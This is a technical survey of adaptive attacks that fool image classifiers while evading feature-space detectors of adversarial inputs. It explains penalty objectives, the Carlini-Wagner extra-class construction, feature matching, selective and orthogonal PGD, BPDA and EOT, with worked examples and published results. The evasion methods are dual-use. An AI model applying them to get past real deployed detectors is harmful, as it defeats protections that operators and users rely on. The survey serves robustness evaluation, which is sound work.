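# Adaptive attacks on feature-space detectors of adversarial inputs

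## Adversarial inputs, hidden features and detectors

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. Typically the input is a photograph, the alteration is too faint for a person to notice, and the classifier is a neural network that confidently names the wrong object. Some researchers try to build classifiers that still label such inputs correctly. Others leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector to recognise and reject altered inputs. A feature-space detector examines the network's hidden activations, the numbers computed between the pixels and the final label, and rejects any input whose activations look unusual. In an adaptive attack, an attacker who knows about the detector designs inputs to pass it as well as to fool the classifier. A detector provides little security unless it can withstand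 such attacks.

### Definitions

For an input $x$, the last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores, $Z(x)_1, \dots, Z(x)_k$, are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one, and the predicted label $C(x)$ is the class with the largest logit. The layers before the last one are called hidden layers. The features of $x$ at a hidden layer $\ell$, written $f_\ell(x)$, are the vector of that layer's activations. Many detectors use the features from the last hidden layer.

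*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input $x'$ that is close to a given image $x$ but whose predicted label differs from the true label of $x$. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses the classifier's prediction on $x$ in place of the true label. The two definitions agree whenever the classifier labels $x$ correctly, and experimenters usually make sure that it does.

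An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular wrong label $t$, so that $C(x') = t$. Because targeted examples are harder to find, they are the stronger test of an attack, and untargeted examples are the stronger test of a defense.

"Close" needs a measure. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the two common measures of distortion are

$$\|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}, \qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|.$$

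The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, in which many tiny changes can add up. The L-infinity norm measures only the largest change to any single value. A common L-infinity limit is 0.031, about 8 steps on the 256-step scale of a digital image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and shifting every one by 0.031 gives an L2 distortion of about 1.7. L2 figures from different papers are not always directly comparable, because some authors, including Athalye and colleagues, divide by the number of pixels.

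The data sets MNIST and CIFAR-10 recur throughout this literature. MNIST consists of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images, 32 by 32 pixels each, of ten kinds of object such as trucks and airplanes. CIFAR-10 is much harder to classify than MNIST, but both are small and easy compared with real photographs.

### Two standard attacks

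Both attacks use the gradient, which gives the direction of small pixel changes that most increases some quantity. Training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a fixed distortion limit $\varepsilon$ and looks for the most damaging image within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

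$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss on the true label $y$, $\theta$ stands for its weights and $\alpha$ is the step size. Each round raises or lowers every pixel value by $\alpha$, whichever increases the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original. For a targeted attack the steps go downhill on the loss for label $t$ instead.

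PGD can get stuck, so attackers usually run it from several random starting points inside the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This led them to conjecture that a network that withstands PGD would withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. The conjecture concerns the loss that the attacker maximizes, and PGD does not optimize against a detector unless the detector's score is part of that loss.

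Attack names in older papers can be confusing. The "basic iterative method" that many detector papers use is essentially PGD without the random start, and the "fast gradient sign method" takes a single large step.

The other standard attack turns the problem round: it insists on the wrong label and looks for the smallest distortion that achieves it. It comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their L2 version solves

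$$\text{minimize}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \mathrm{loss}(x'),$$
$$\mathrm{loss}(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The inner difference is the strongest rival class's logit minus the target's. If the target's logit is 3 and the best rival's is 7, the loss is 4, and gradient steps raise the target's logit and lower the rival's. The loss reaches zero when the two are equal. With $\kappa = 0$ it can fall no further, so only the distance term still affects the search, which settles on an image that barely crosses the boundary between the classes. With $\kappa = 5$ the loss keeps falling until the target leads by 5. This produces a high-confidence adversarial example, which lies well past the decision boundary and usually requires more distortion.

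Software libraries sometimes write the same loss differently. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents one such library, adds $\kappa$ to the difference and sets negative results to zero. The two versions differ only by a constant, but in the library's version a loss of zero means the attack has reached the full margin.

High-confidence examples matter because they transfer better from one network to another. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and attacked the first. The share of examples that also fooled the second rose steadily with $\kappa$ and reached nearly 100% at about $\kappa = 20$.

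The constant $c$ controls the trade-off between distortion and success. If it is too small, the image hardly changes and keeps its label. If it is too large, the first steps move the image greedily towards the wrong label, and it ends up further from the original than necessary. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave worse examples. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest $c$ that succeeds. In their comparison of loss functions, they allowed 20 rounds of search with 10,000 gradient steps in each.

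The loss uses logits rather than probabilities for a related reason. The target class's probability is almost flat near the original image and climbs steeply further along the search, so a $c$ large enough to start the search is far too large once the climb begins. Logits change at a much steadier rate. Adding a detector's score to the objective creates the same difficulty.

### Why researchers turned to detection

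Early defenses tried to make classifiers label adversarial inputs correctly. Defensive distillation, a leading proposal of 2016, trained a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first one, and it appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks raised the success rate back to 100%. Distillation had made the logits roughly a hundred times larger, which caused the gradients that older attacks relied on to round to zero. It only slightly increased the distortion needed to fool the network. On MNIST, the average L2 distortion for a random target was 1.76 on an ordinary network and 2.2 on a distilled one.

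Other proposals fared little better, and in 2017 Carlini and Wagner gave these failures as the reason recent work had turned to detection. They counted ten detection schemes in seven papers that had appeared within about a year. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) give the same explanation in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*.

Detection also looks easier than correct classification, because a detector only has to recognize that something is wrong with an image, not work out what it shows. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) had semi-autonomous systems in mind, where an alarm could switch off the automation and call for a human. Meanwhile, the older work on making classifiers robust continued. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on PGD examples, a method known as adversarial training, and in 2017 reported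 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack. This was an advance, but the networks still misclassified more than half of the images.

### The hypothesis behind feature-space detectors

These detectors rely on adversarial inputs producing features unlike those of clean data. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) give a geometric argument for this. Natural images lie on a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel arrays. Moving along the surface changes what an image shows, so an adversarial change, which a person would not find meaningful, must push the image off it. On this view, deep layers flatten and simplify the surface, which makes them a better place than pixel space to measure an input's distance from it.

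Ma and colleagues, summarising earlier work, describe adversarial regions as improbable and close to the data manifold but not on it. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the detector SafetyNet was based on the hypothesis that adversarial images activate different patterns of units in the late layers than clean images do.

The argument is plausible but unproven, and Feinman and colleagues present it as an intuition and an assumption. The attacks they considered were not designed to keep the features ordinary. An input can also lie off the manifold in pixel space and still land among ordinary points in feature space, since a layer can map very different images to similar vectors. Feinman and colleagues also describe a case in which the adversarial image sits very near the region of the wrong class, and they concede that a density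 score may not work well there. The central question about adaptive attacks is whether an attacker can deliberately create that case.

### How a detector is built

Most feature-space detectors follow the same recipe:

1. Choose one or more hidden layers, run clean training images through the network and store their features.
2. Fit a description of those features, such as the average vector for each class or the density of points around a location.
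3. Turn the description into an anomaly score $A(x)$, with higher values meaning more suspicious, and combine the scores if there are several layers.
4. Pick a threshold $\tau$ using clean images held out from the fitting, for example the value that 5% of them exceed. In use, the detector rejects $x$ if $A(x) > \tau$ and otherwise lets the classifier's label stand.

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) compute the mean feature vector of each class at each layer, along with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. They use these to score an input by its distance to the nearest class. The final score is a weighted sum of the layer scores. They set the weights by training a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, on validation samples. *Unity is strength* (2021) describes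 detectors that also end with a logistic regression, which turns the layer scores into a probability that the input is adversarial.

That last step often uses adversarial examples for training, even where the scores come from clean data alone. Feinman and colleagues' plain density detector needs no adversarial examples. To train their combined detector, which adds a measure of the network's uncertainty, they attacked every correctly classified training image with four methods and fitted a logistic regression to the results. Ma and colleagues train on clean, adversarial and noisy images, and label the noisy ones as harmless so that the detector does not learn to flag any disturbance. Lee and colleagues report that weights tuned on the fast gradient sign method can also work against more complex attacks. Metzen and colleagues skip the fitted description and train a small network on hidden activations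 to tell clean inputs from adversarial ones.

Feinman and colleagues objected that the training in Metzen's approach covers only an unknown share of the possible attacks. The objection is good, and it also applies, though less strongly, to their own combined detector.

### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner, following earlier work on evasion, distinguish three levels of knowledge, which differ in how much the attacker knows about the detector.

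| Attacker | Knows | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious ("zero-knowledge") | The classifier only | Run a standard attack and ignore the detector |
| Limited-knowledge | The classifier, the kind of detector and how its builders trained it | Build a substitute detector from other data, attack that, and hope the result carries over |
| White-box ("perfect-knowledge") | All parameters of both | Attack classifier and detector together |

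Metzen and colleagues call an attacker "static" if they have access only to the classifier, and "dynamic" if they also have the detector and its gradient. They point out that assuming a dynamic attacker is a stronger assumption, because a system must often show its users a label but can keep the detector's verdict to itself. But an attacker who doesn't know the detector's parameters can still build a substitute. The limited-knowledge test measures how much protection secrecy gives. It is informative only if the oblivious attack has failed and the white-box attack has succeeded. If the oblivious attack works, the attacker needs no substitute, and if the white-box attack fails, a weaker attacker should fail too.

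An adaptive attack on a feature-space detector succeeds when its output $x'$ meets three conditions at once:

$$C(x') \neq y, \qquad A(x') \le \tau, \qquad \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

An attack succeeds when the classifier is wrong, the detector accepts the input, and the distortion stays within the limit. In a targeted attack, the first condition becomes $C(x') = t$. Some experiments set no limit and report the average distortion needed, so the added difficulty of evading the detector appears as greater distortion rather than a lower success rate. To meet the first two conditions together, attackers usually minimize a joint objective, a loss that is low when the label is wrong and the anomaly score is low.

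### Measuring detection

Suppose a detector has a threshold of 5.5. It gives five clean images the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and four adversarial images, all of which fool the classifier, the scores 5, 6, 8 and 9.

- The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects. Only the image with score 7 exceeds the threshold, so the rate is 1 in 5, or 20%.
- The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it rejects: 3 in 4, or 75%.
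- The bypass rate is the share of successful adversarial inputs that it accepts, here 1 in 4, or 25%. "Successful" refers to the classifier. An altered image that keeps its correct label does not count, even if the detector lets it through.

Raising the threshold to 7 lowers the false-positive rate to zero, but it also lowers the true-positive rate to 50% and raises the bypass rate to 50%. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is chance. In the example, the adversarial image scores higher in 18 of the 20 pairs of one adversarial and one clean image, so the AUROC is 90%. Despite this high AUROC, the detector misses at least half of the attacks at every threshold with no false positives.

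Lee and colleagues call clean inputs "positive", so their "true negative rate at 95% true positive rate" is what this report calls the true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate. Feinman and colleagues count noisy images among the clean ones when they compute AUROC, which makes their figures hard to compare with results on untouched images alone.

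## How an attack optimizes against the classifier and the detector at once

PGD works well against a lone classifier because the only constraint, the distortion limit, is easy to enforce by clipping. If the attacker keeps minimizing the classification loss, a detector adds a constraint on the anomaly score that clipping cannot enforce, because the images the detector accepts form a region with a complicated shape. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) points out that minimizing the anomaly score instead does not help, because the wrong label then becomes the constraint that is hard to enforce. Attacks differ mainly in how they handle the remaining constraint.

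### A penalty on the anomaly score

The simplest joint objective adds the anomaly score to the classification loss:

$$\text{minimize}\quad L(x') + \lambda A(x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $L$ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards the target label $t$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much classification loss the attacker will accept to lower the anomaly score by one unit.

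Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, measured the effect of this weight. They attacked a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and penalized the statistical distance between the features of perturbed and clean images. The detector inspected sets of 300 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of clean sets. With a weight of 1, every perturbed image fooled the classifier, but the detector flagged 20% of the sets. With a weight of 32, 97% of the images fooled the classifier and the detector flagged 6% of the sets, close to its false-alarm rate. With a weight of 128, the detector flagged only 0.3% of the sets, but just 58% of the images fooled the classifier. Kaya and colleagues had to search weights from 0 to 128 to find one that worked well against both the classifier and the detector.

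A small example shows why only some weights work. Suppose the detector's threshold is 5 and three images lie within the distortion limit. The "logit gap" is the highest logit among the other labels minus the target label's logit, so a negative gap means the classifier outputs the target label.

| Image | Logit gap | Anomaly score | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −3 | 9 | −3 + 9λ |
| Q | −1 | 4 | −1 + 4λ |
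| R | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Only Q both fools the classifier and passes the detector. Q has the lowest joint loss when $\lambda$ is between 0.4 and 1.25. Below that range the lowest loss is at P, which the detector rejects, and above it the lowest loss is at R, which the classifier still labels correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues call such outcomes perturbation waste, meaning that the attack has used its limited distortion to satisfy one condition by far more than necessary while the other remains unmet.

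Cutting each term off at zero once its condition holds solves part of the problem. If the attacker replaces the gap by $\max(\text{gap}, 0)$ and the score by $\max(A - 5, 0)$, the losses become $4\lambda$ for P, 0 for Q and 4 for R, so Q has the lowest loss for every positive weight. Carlini and Wagner cut off their penalty in this way. But the cut-off corrects only the location of the minimum. While an image still fails both conditions, each gradient step follows the weighted sum of two gradients, and a poor weight can lead the search to a point from which it never reaches an image that meets both. Bryniarski and colleagues note that the weight has to work at both the start and the end of the search, and that in the worst case no single value does.

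### One classifier with an extra class

Carlini and Wagner found a way to avoid a separate weight. They merged the classifier and the detector into one function $G$ that behaves like a classifier with an additional class, "adversarial", and then ran their ordinary attack on $G$. With $N$ real classes, classifier logits $Z_F$ and a detector logit $Z_D$ that is positive when the detector rejects the input,

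$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1. \end{cases}$$

If $Z_D$ is positive, the last entry is larger than every real logit and $G$ outputs "adversarial". If $Z_D$ is negative, the last entry is smaller than the largest real logit and $G$ outputs the classifier's label. (The formula assumes that the largest real logit is positive.) An image that $G$ assigns to the target class therefore fools the classifier and passes the detector.

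For example, if three classes have logits 2, 7 and 5 and the detector logit is 0.5, the extra entry, for the "adversarial" class, is (0.5 + 1) × 7 = 10.5. An attacker targeting the third class then has a loss of 10.5 − 5 = 5.5. Because the "adversarial" class has the highest logit, the next steps work mostly against the detector. If they lower the detector logit to −0.2 and the other logits don't change, the extra entry falls to 5.6. The second class now has the highest logit, 7, so the attack turns to the classifier. The loss uses the highest logit among the non-target classes, so the attacker does not have to choose how to weight the classifier against the detector.

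The attack still needs a single constant $c$ that works throughout the search, so Carlini and Wagner built $G$ to be mostly linear in the logits. Multiplying by the largest logit puts the detector's entry on the same scale as the other entries.

They first used $G$ against a detection network that Gong, Wang and Ku had trained on raw MNIST images. The attack succeeded every time, with a mean L2 distortion of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the unprotected classifier. The same function worked against the detector that Metzen and colleagues had attached to hidden layers.

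### A detector that the combined classifier failed to beat

$G$ performed much worse on another detector, and the reason was the choice of loss. Besides their density score, Feinman and colleagues had proposed a score based on dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units. Dropout is normally a training device. Feinman and colleagues left it on at test time, ran each input through the network repeatedly and measured how much the answers varied. They expected clean images to get nearly the same answer on each run and adversarial images to get less stable ones. Writing $F_r(x)$ for the output probabilities on run $r$, the anomaly score over $R$ runs is

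$$U(x) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \|F_r(x)\|_2^2 \;-\; \Big\|\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} F_r(x)\Big\|_2^2 .$$

This is the variance of each class's probability, summed over the classes. If every run returns $(1, 0)$, the score is 0. If half return $(1, 0)$ and half $(0, 1)$, the first term is 1, the second is 0.5, and the score is 0.5. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and a threshold of 0.02.

Carlini and Wagner first attacked the classifier alone, and the detector caught 75% of their adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. They then built $G$ as before, with $U(x) - \tau$ in place of the detector logit, and attacked it. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. A researcher who stopped there would have reported that the defense held up fairly well against a white-box adaptive attack.

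The attack had failed because the two parts of $G$ differed in scale. The classifier's entries are logits, but $U$ is computed from probabilities, which Carlini and Wagner had avoided in their original attack because probabilities change unevenly. The detector's signal can also be faint. With a largest logit of 10 and an uncertainty of 0.03, which is enough for rejection, the extra entry is 1.01 × 10 = 10.1. This exceeds the largest logit by only 0.1, while logits often differ from each other by several units. No constant $c$ suited both parts, and gradient descent rarely found an image that satisfied them together.

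Carlini and Wagner's repair left $U$ out of the objective altogether. If the network gives the target label whichever units are off, its answers will vary little and $U$ will be small. So they drew $K$ fixed copies of the network, each with its own random selection of units switched off, and minimized the ordinary loss summed over all the copies:

$$\mathrm{loss}'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

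Every term is now a difference of logits. Agreement on the label does not guarantee a small variance, because the runs could assign the same label with very different degrees of confidence. In practice, agreement was enough for the new attack to succeed 98% of the time.

Evading the dropout detector raised the mean L2 distortion on MNIST from 2.05 to 3.68, near the point at which people start to notice the change. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which was still imperceptible. The attack has to fool many versions of the network at once, much as a transferred example has to fool a network the attacker has never seen. Transferable examples on CIFAR-10 already needed about four times the usual distortion. On MNIST, 90% of the examples also fooled a second network trained on different data, and 98% did when the attackers allowed 15% more distortion. Carlini and Wagner counted this as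 the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. The detector did make attacks harder by requiring more distortion, but the 60% detection rate mostly reflected a badly built loss.

### Fooling the classifier first

The two requirements can also be taken one after the other. Carlini and Wagner designed a two-phase attack for Feinman and colleagues' density detector. In the first phase they ran their ordinary attack, which produces an image with the target label that the detector usually rejects. In the second they started from that image and minimized

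$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\mathrm{loss}(x') + \max(A(x') - m,\, 0)\big),$$

where $A$ is the negative logarithm of the density score and $m$ is the median of $A$ on the training set. The classification loss stays in the objective so that the label does not slip back while the score comes down.

Splitting the attack into two phases allows a different $c$ in each. A value suited to moving a clean image across the decision boundary may work badly for adjusting an image that has already crossed it. The cut-off at the median is also stricter than evading the detector requires. Once the penalty reaches zero, the image scores as less suspicious than half of the training images, while the detector rejects only the most unusual few percent. This leaves a safety margin but probably adds some distortion.

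The second phase does not need gradients. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed this in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by attacking a detector by Hu and colleagues that used two opposed checks. It rejected an input if random noise changed the predicted probabilities too much, or if an attack needed too many steps to change the label. An image just over the decision boundary fails the first check, and a high-confidence one fails the second. Hu and colleagues had tested their detector with a loss that summed four terms, two of which had no usable derivative. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the classification term had outweighed the others. They ran 100 steps of PGD to get a high-confidence adversarial example, then used binary search along the straight line between it and the original image to look for a point that passed both checks. If they found none, they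 started again with a new example. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

### Matching the features of a clean image

Another design drops both the classification loss and the anomaly score. The attacker picks a clean "guide" image $x_g$ from another class and changes $x$ until its features resemble the guide's. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced this attack, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) writes its objective as

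$$\text{minimize}\quad \|f_\ell(x') - f_\ell(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty < \varepsilon.$$

Everything the network computes after layer $\ell$ depends only on the features at layer $\ell$. If the altered image's features at that layer matched the guide's exactly, the image would get the guide's label, and any detector that reads that layer would give it the guide's anomaly score. The attacker only has to choose a guide that the detector accepts. The attack has one term to minimize and no weight to tune, and the attacker needs to know nothing about the detector except which layer it reads.

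In practice, the features match only approximately, but this is usually enough for the network to give the altered image the guide's label. Sabour and colleagues took 100 random pairs of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and matched features at a late layer while allowing each pixel value to change by up to 10 steps out of 255. The network never gave the altered image its original label, and in 95 of the 100 cases it gave the guide's label, although the objective does not include labels. With several other networks, the share was between 97% and 100%. Matching layers close to the input was harder and required larger changes.

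Tramèr and colleagues used logit matching to attack a detector that Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann had published in 2019. The detector adds random noise to an input and checks whether the logits shift more than they would for a clean image. This test can detect standard attacks. PGD produces images with abnormally high confidence, which noise reduces sharply, while the Carlini–Wagner attack stops so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes the label. A clean image of another class has neither property, so its logits make a good target for the attack to match. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann had reported a detection rate of 71%. Logit matching fooled the classifier every time and cut the detection rate to 17%, or 10% for a version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise.

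Feature matching is weaker when the detector uses a layer that the attacker did not match. Kaya and colleagues tested this with their own attack, which matches the features of a whole batch of images to those of a set of clean ones. When they matched only the fifth layer of the ResNet-50, a detector at that layer flagged 3% of the sets of 100 images, and a detector at the fourteenth layer flagged all of them. Matching every layer to one guide image also looks difficult, because an altered image that is close to its guide at one layer may well be far from it at another. Kaya and colleagues ranked pictures of horses by their distance from each of a set of ship pictures and compared the rankings at different layers. The rank correlation was 0.77 between the second and fifth layers, but only 0.16 between the second and fourteenth.

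Kaya and colleagues solved this by matching a set of altered images to a set of clean ones at every layer at once. For each target class, they drew a random guide set of clean images and used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two sets of points lie as distributions, as the penalty. Summing the MMD over all layers with equal weights produced the images described earlier. Of these, 97% fooled the classifier, and detectors at the individual layers flagged at most 3% of the sets of 100. An altered image no longer has to follow one guide through the whole network, and they found that it resembles different clean images at different layers. However, the attacker again has to tune a weight in the objective.

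### Selective and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and colleagues returned to PGD and asked which gradient each step should follow. Their selective attack never adds the two losses. At every step it checks the current label and moves along

$$-\nabla L(x') \ \text{ if } C(x') \ne t, \qquad -\nabla A(x') \ \text{ if } C(x') = t.$$

The attack's steps push the input toward label $t$ until the classifier assigns it, then lower the detector's anomaly score. If one of these later steps undoes the label, the next step targets the classifier again. Because the attack never mixes the two gradients, it needs no weight to balance them, and a difference in their scale does no harm.

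Tramèr and colleagues had used a similar switch a year earlier. Their attack moved on to the detector only after the target class's logit led by a constant $\kappa$, so that a slight disturbance would not flip the label back. They were attacking a defense by Yin and colleagues that has a separate detector for each class and uses only the detector for the predicted class. Yin and colleagues had tested it with their own switching attack, but once the label was wrong, that attack raised the acceptance score of whichever wrong-class detector gave the highest score, even if it was not the detector for the predicted class. A lower loss therefore didn't always bring the image closer to fooling the defense. Tramèr and colleagues fixed a target class, optimized only against that class's detector, and repeated the attack for each of the nine wrong classes. At a 5% false-positive rate, the defense's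 accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%, though some of the improvement may come from trying every target.

The selective attack can still go back and forth. Bryniarski and colleagues observe that the gradients of the classifier and the detector often point in nearly opposite directions, so that each step for one undoes part of the last step for the other. Their second attack removes from each step the part that affects the other objective. Let $u$ be the direction that most helps to fool the classifier and $v$ the direction that most helps to pass the detector. When the classifier needs work, the orthogonal step is

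$$u_\perp = u - \frac{u\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v,$$

and when the detector needs work, $u$ and $v$ change places. (In the published formula the labels on the projection run against the usual convention, but the accompanying text describes this step.)

Take an image with just two pixels, with $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (-0.8, 0.6)$. Both have length 1, and their dot product is −0.8, so the two aims largely conflict. A plain step along $u$ makes a full unit of progress on the classifier and loses 0.8 units on the detector. The orthogonal step is

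$$u_\perp = (1, 0) + 0.8\,(-0.8,\, 0.6) = (0.36,\, 0.48).$$

The step's dot product with $u$ is 0.36, so it still helps to fool the classifier. Its dot product with $v$ is −0.288 + 0.288 = 0, so the anomaly score does not change to first order. A step of finite size will still change the score slightly, because the gradient changes along the way.

The same two directions also show why a fixed penalty weight can fail. A joint step follows $u + \lambda v = (1 - 0.8\lambda,\ 0.6\lambda)$. It makes progress of $1 - 0.8\lambda$ on the classifier and $\lambda - 0.8$ on the detector, and both are positive only if $\lambda$ lies between 0.8 and 1.25. If the detector's gradient were ten times as long later in the search, the useful range would be 0.08 to 0.125, and a step with a weight that had worked before would now reverse progress on the classifier. Changing the length of $v$ does not change $u_\perp$.

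If the two gradients are exactly opposed, the projection is zero and there is no orthogonal step to take. The sign operation in ordinary L-infinity PGD would also make the step no longer orthogonal. For example, it turns (0.36, 0.48) into (1, 1), whose dot product with $v$ is −0.2. Bryniarski and colleagues write their update without the sign operation. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) restates the rule for untargeted attacks so that the steps against the classifier apply while it still predicts the true label.

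Bryniarski and colleagues tried the method on four previously unbroken detectors, setting the false-positive rate of each at 5%. With an L-infinity limit of 0.031, the orthogonal attack reached its randomly chosen target undetected in every case. With a tighter limit of 0.01, the orthogonal attack succeeded 93% of the time and the selective attack 91% against one detector, but the figures were 37% and 83% against another. Neither version is always stronger, so a careful evaluator would run both. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack blindly, since it is only one way to avoid wasted distortion and may not suit the next defense.

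### When the score has no useful gradient

All of these attacks except the binary search need a gradient that points in a useful direction, which some detectors do not provide. Athalye and colleagues call gradients shattered if they do not exist or are wrong, for instance because the defense rounds its inputs, and stochastic if they change from run to run because the defense is randomized.

Attackers can get around shattered gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). To compute a gradient, a network first runs a forward pass, which calculates the output, and then a backward pass, which calculates how small changes in each pixel would affect that output. Suppose a detector rounds a feature of 2.7 to 3. A small change in the feature leaves the result at 3, so the backward pass gives a gradient of zero and the attack stalls. With BPDA, the attacker keeps the rounding on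 the forward pass but treats its output as equal to its input on the backward pass. More generally, the attacker can replace a non-differentiable step on the backward pass with any differentiable function that approximates it.

When the troublesome step is a preprocessor $g$ that returns something close to its input, such as a filter that removes noise, the approximation amounts to

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

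In Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real filter, takes the gradient at the filtered image and applies it to the unfiltered one, as if the filter were the identity function. Such an approximation must be used only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used one on both passes, the attack became many times less effective against one defense and useless against another. Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA usually needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

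One of the four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked works on pixels rather than hidden features. It rounds the differences between neighbouring pixels and counts how often each pair of values occurs. These counts are not differentiable, so the team replaced them with a differentiable approximation, and 98.8% of their targeted attacks then succeeded at the 0.01 limit. The team had also replaced the detector's original final classifier with a small neural network, so the result shows that the pixel counts are a poor basis for detection, not that the complete published system fails.

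BPDA does not work for every loss. Tramèr and colleagues caution that it suits functions that are already almost differentiable. Hu and colleagues had applied it to the two terms of their four-term loss that are hard to differentiate, which is partly why Tramèr and colleagues abandoned that loss and searched along a line instead.

A gradient can also exist but be of little use. Xiao and colleagues built networks that keep only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input alters which activations are kept, so the output jumps, and each gradient is accurate only very close to the input where it was computed. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at every step of their attack, which smooths out the jumps and reveals the overall slope. After 100 steps, an ordinary network of this type had 0% accuracy, and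 an adversarially trained one had 0.16%, down from a claimed 50%. These networks were classifiers, but the same averaging could help against a detector whose anomaly score jumps in the same way.

For random defenses the standard tool is expectation over transformation (EOT). A single run gives the gradient for one random draw, which may say little about the next. The attacker instead aims at the average output over all draws. The gradient of that average equals the average of the single gradients, so a sample of $n$ draws is enough to estimate it. With $h(x,\omega)$ for the output under the random draw $\omega$, and $\bar h(x)$ for its average over all draws,

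$$\nabla_x \bar h(x) \approx \frac{\nabla_x h(x,\omega_1) + \cdots + \nabla_x h(x,\omega_n)}{n}.$$

The repaired attack on the dropout detector follows the same idea, with a fixed set of random draws.

Tramèr and colleagues measured how much the averaging adds in an attack on ME-Net, a defense that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. BPDA alone reduced ME-Net's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 35%, in line with the ME-Net paper's own results. Averaging the BPDA gradient over 40 random deletions at each step reduced it to 15%. Most of the remaining accuracy probably had nothing to do with gradients, because even without the preprocessing they could not push the underlying classifier's accuracy below 10%.

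The averaging has to happen inside each attack step. An earlier evaluation of another random defense instead averaged the finished perturbations from several separate attacks on the same image, but averaging perturbations that fail usually produces another that fails. Averaging also cannot make up for a poor objective. When Roth and colleagues tested their noise-based detector against PGD with EOT, few attacks succeeded, because PGD still pushed the confidence abnormally high. When Tramèr and colleagues applied the same averaging to logit matching, the detection rate fell from 17% to zero.

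Finally, some scores have a good gradient that takes a lot of computation. A density score compares an input with the stored features of the training images, and the attacker has to repeat the comparison at every one of hundreds or thousands of steps. Carlini and Wagner reduced this work in their two-phase attack by drawing 100 training images at random at the start, less than 5% of the total, and optimizing against those alone. This is safe as long as the attacker checks the finished image against the complete detector. With a small sample, an image may come to resemble the sampled points more than the data as a whole. Kaya and colleagues guarded against this by drawing three guide sets and averaging the penalty over them. Even using features from every layer, each of their steps took only 30 to 40% longer than a step of ordinary PGD.

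## Kernel density and nearest-neighbour detectors

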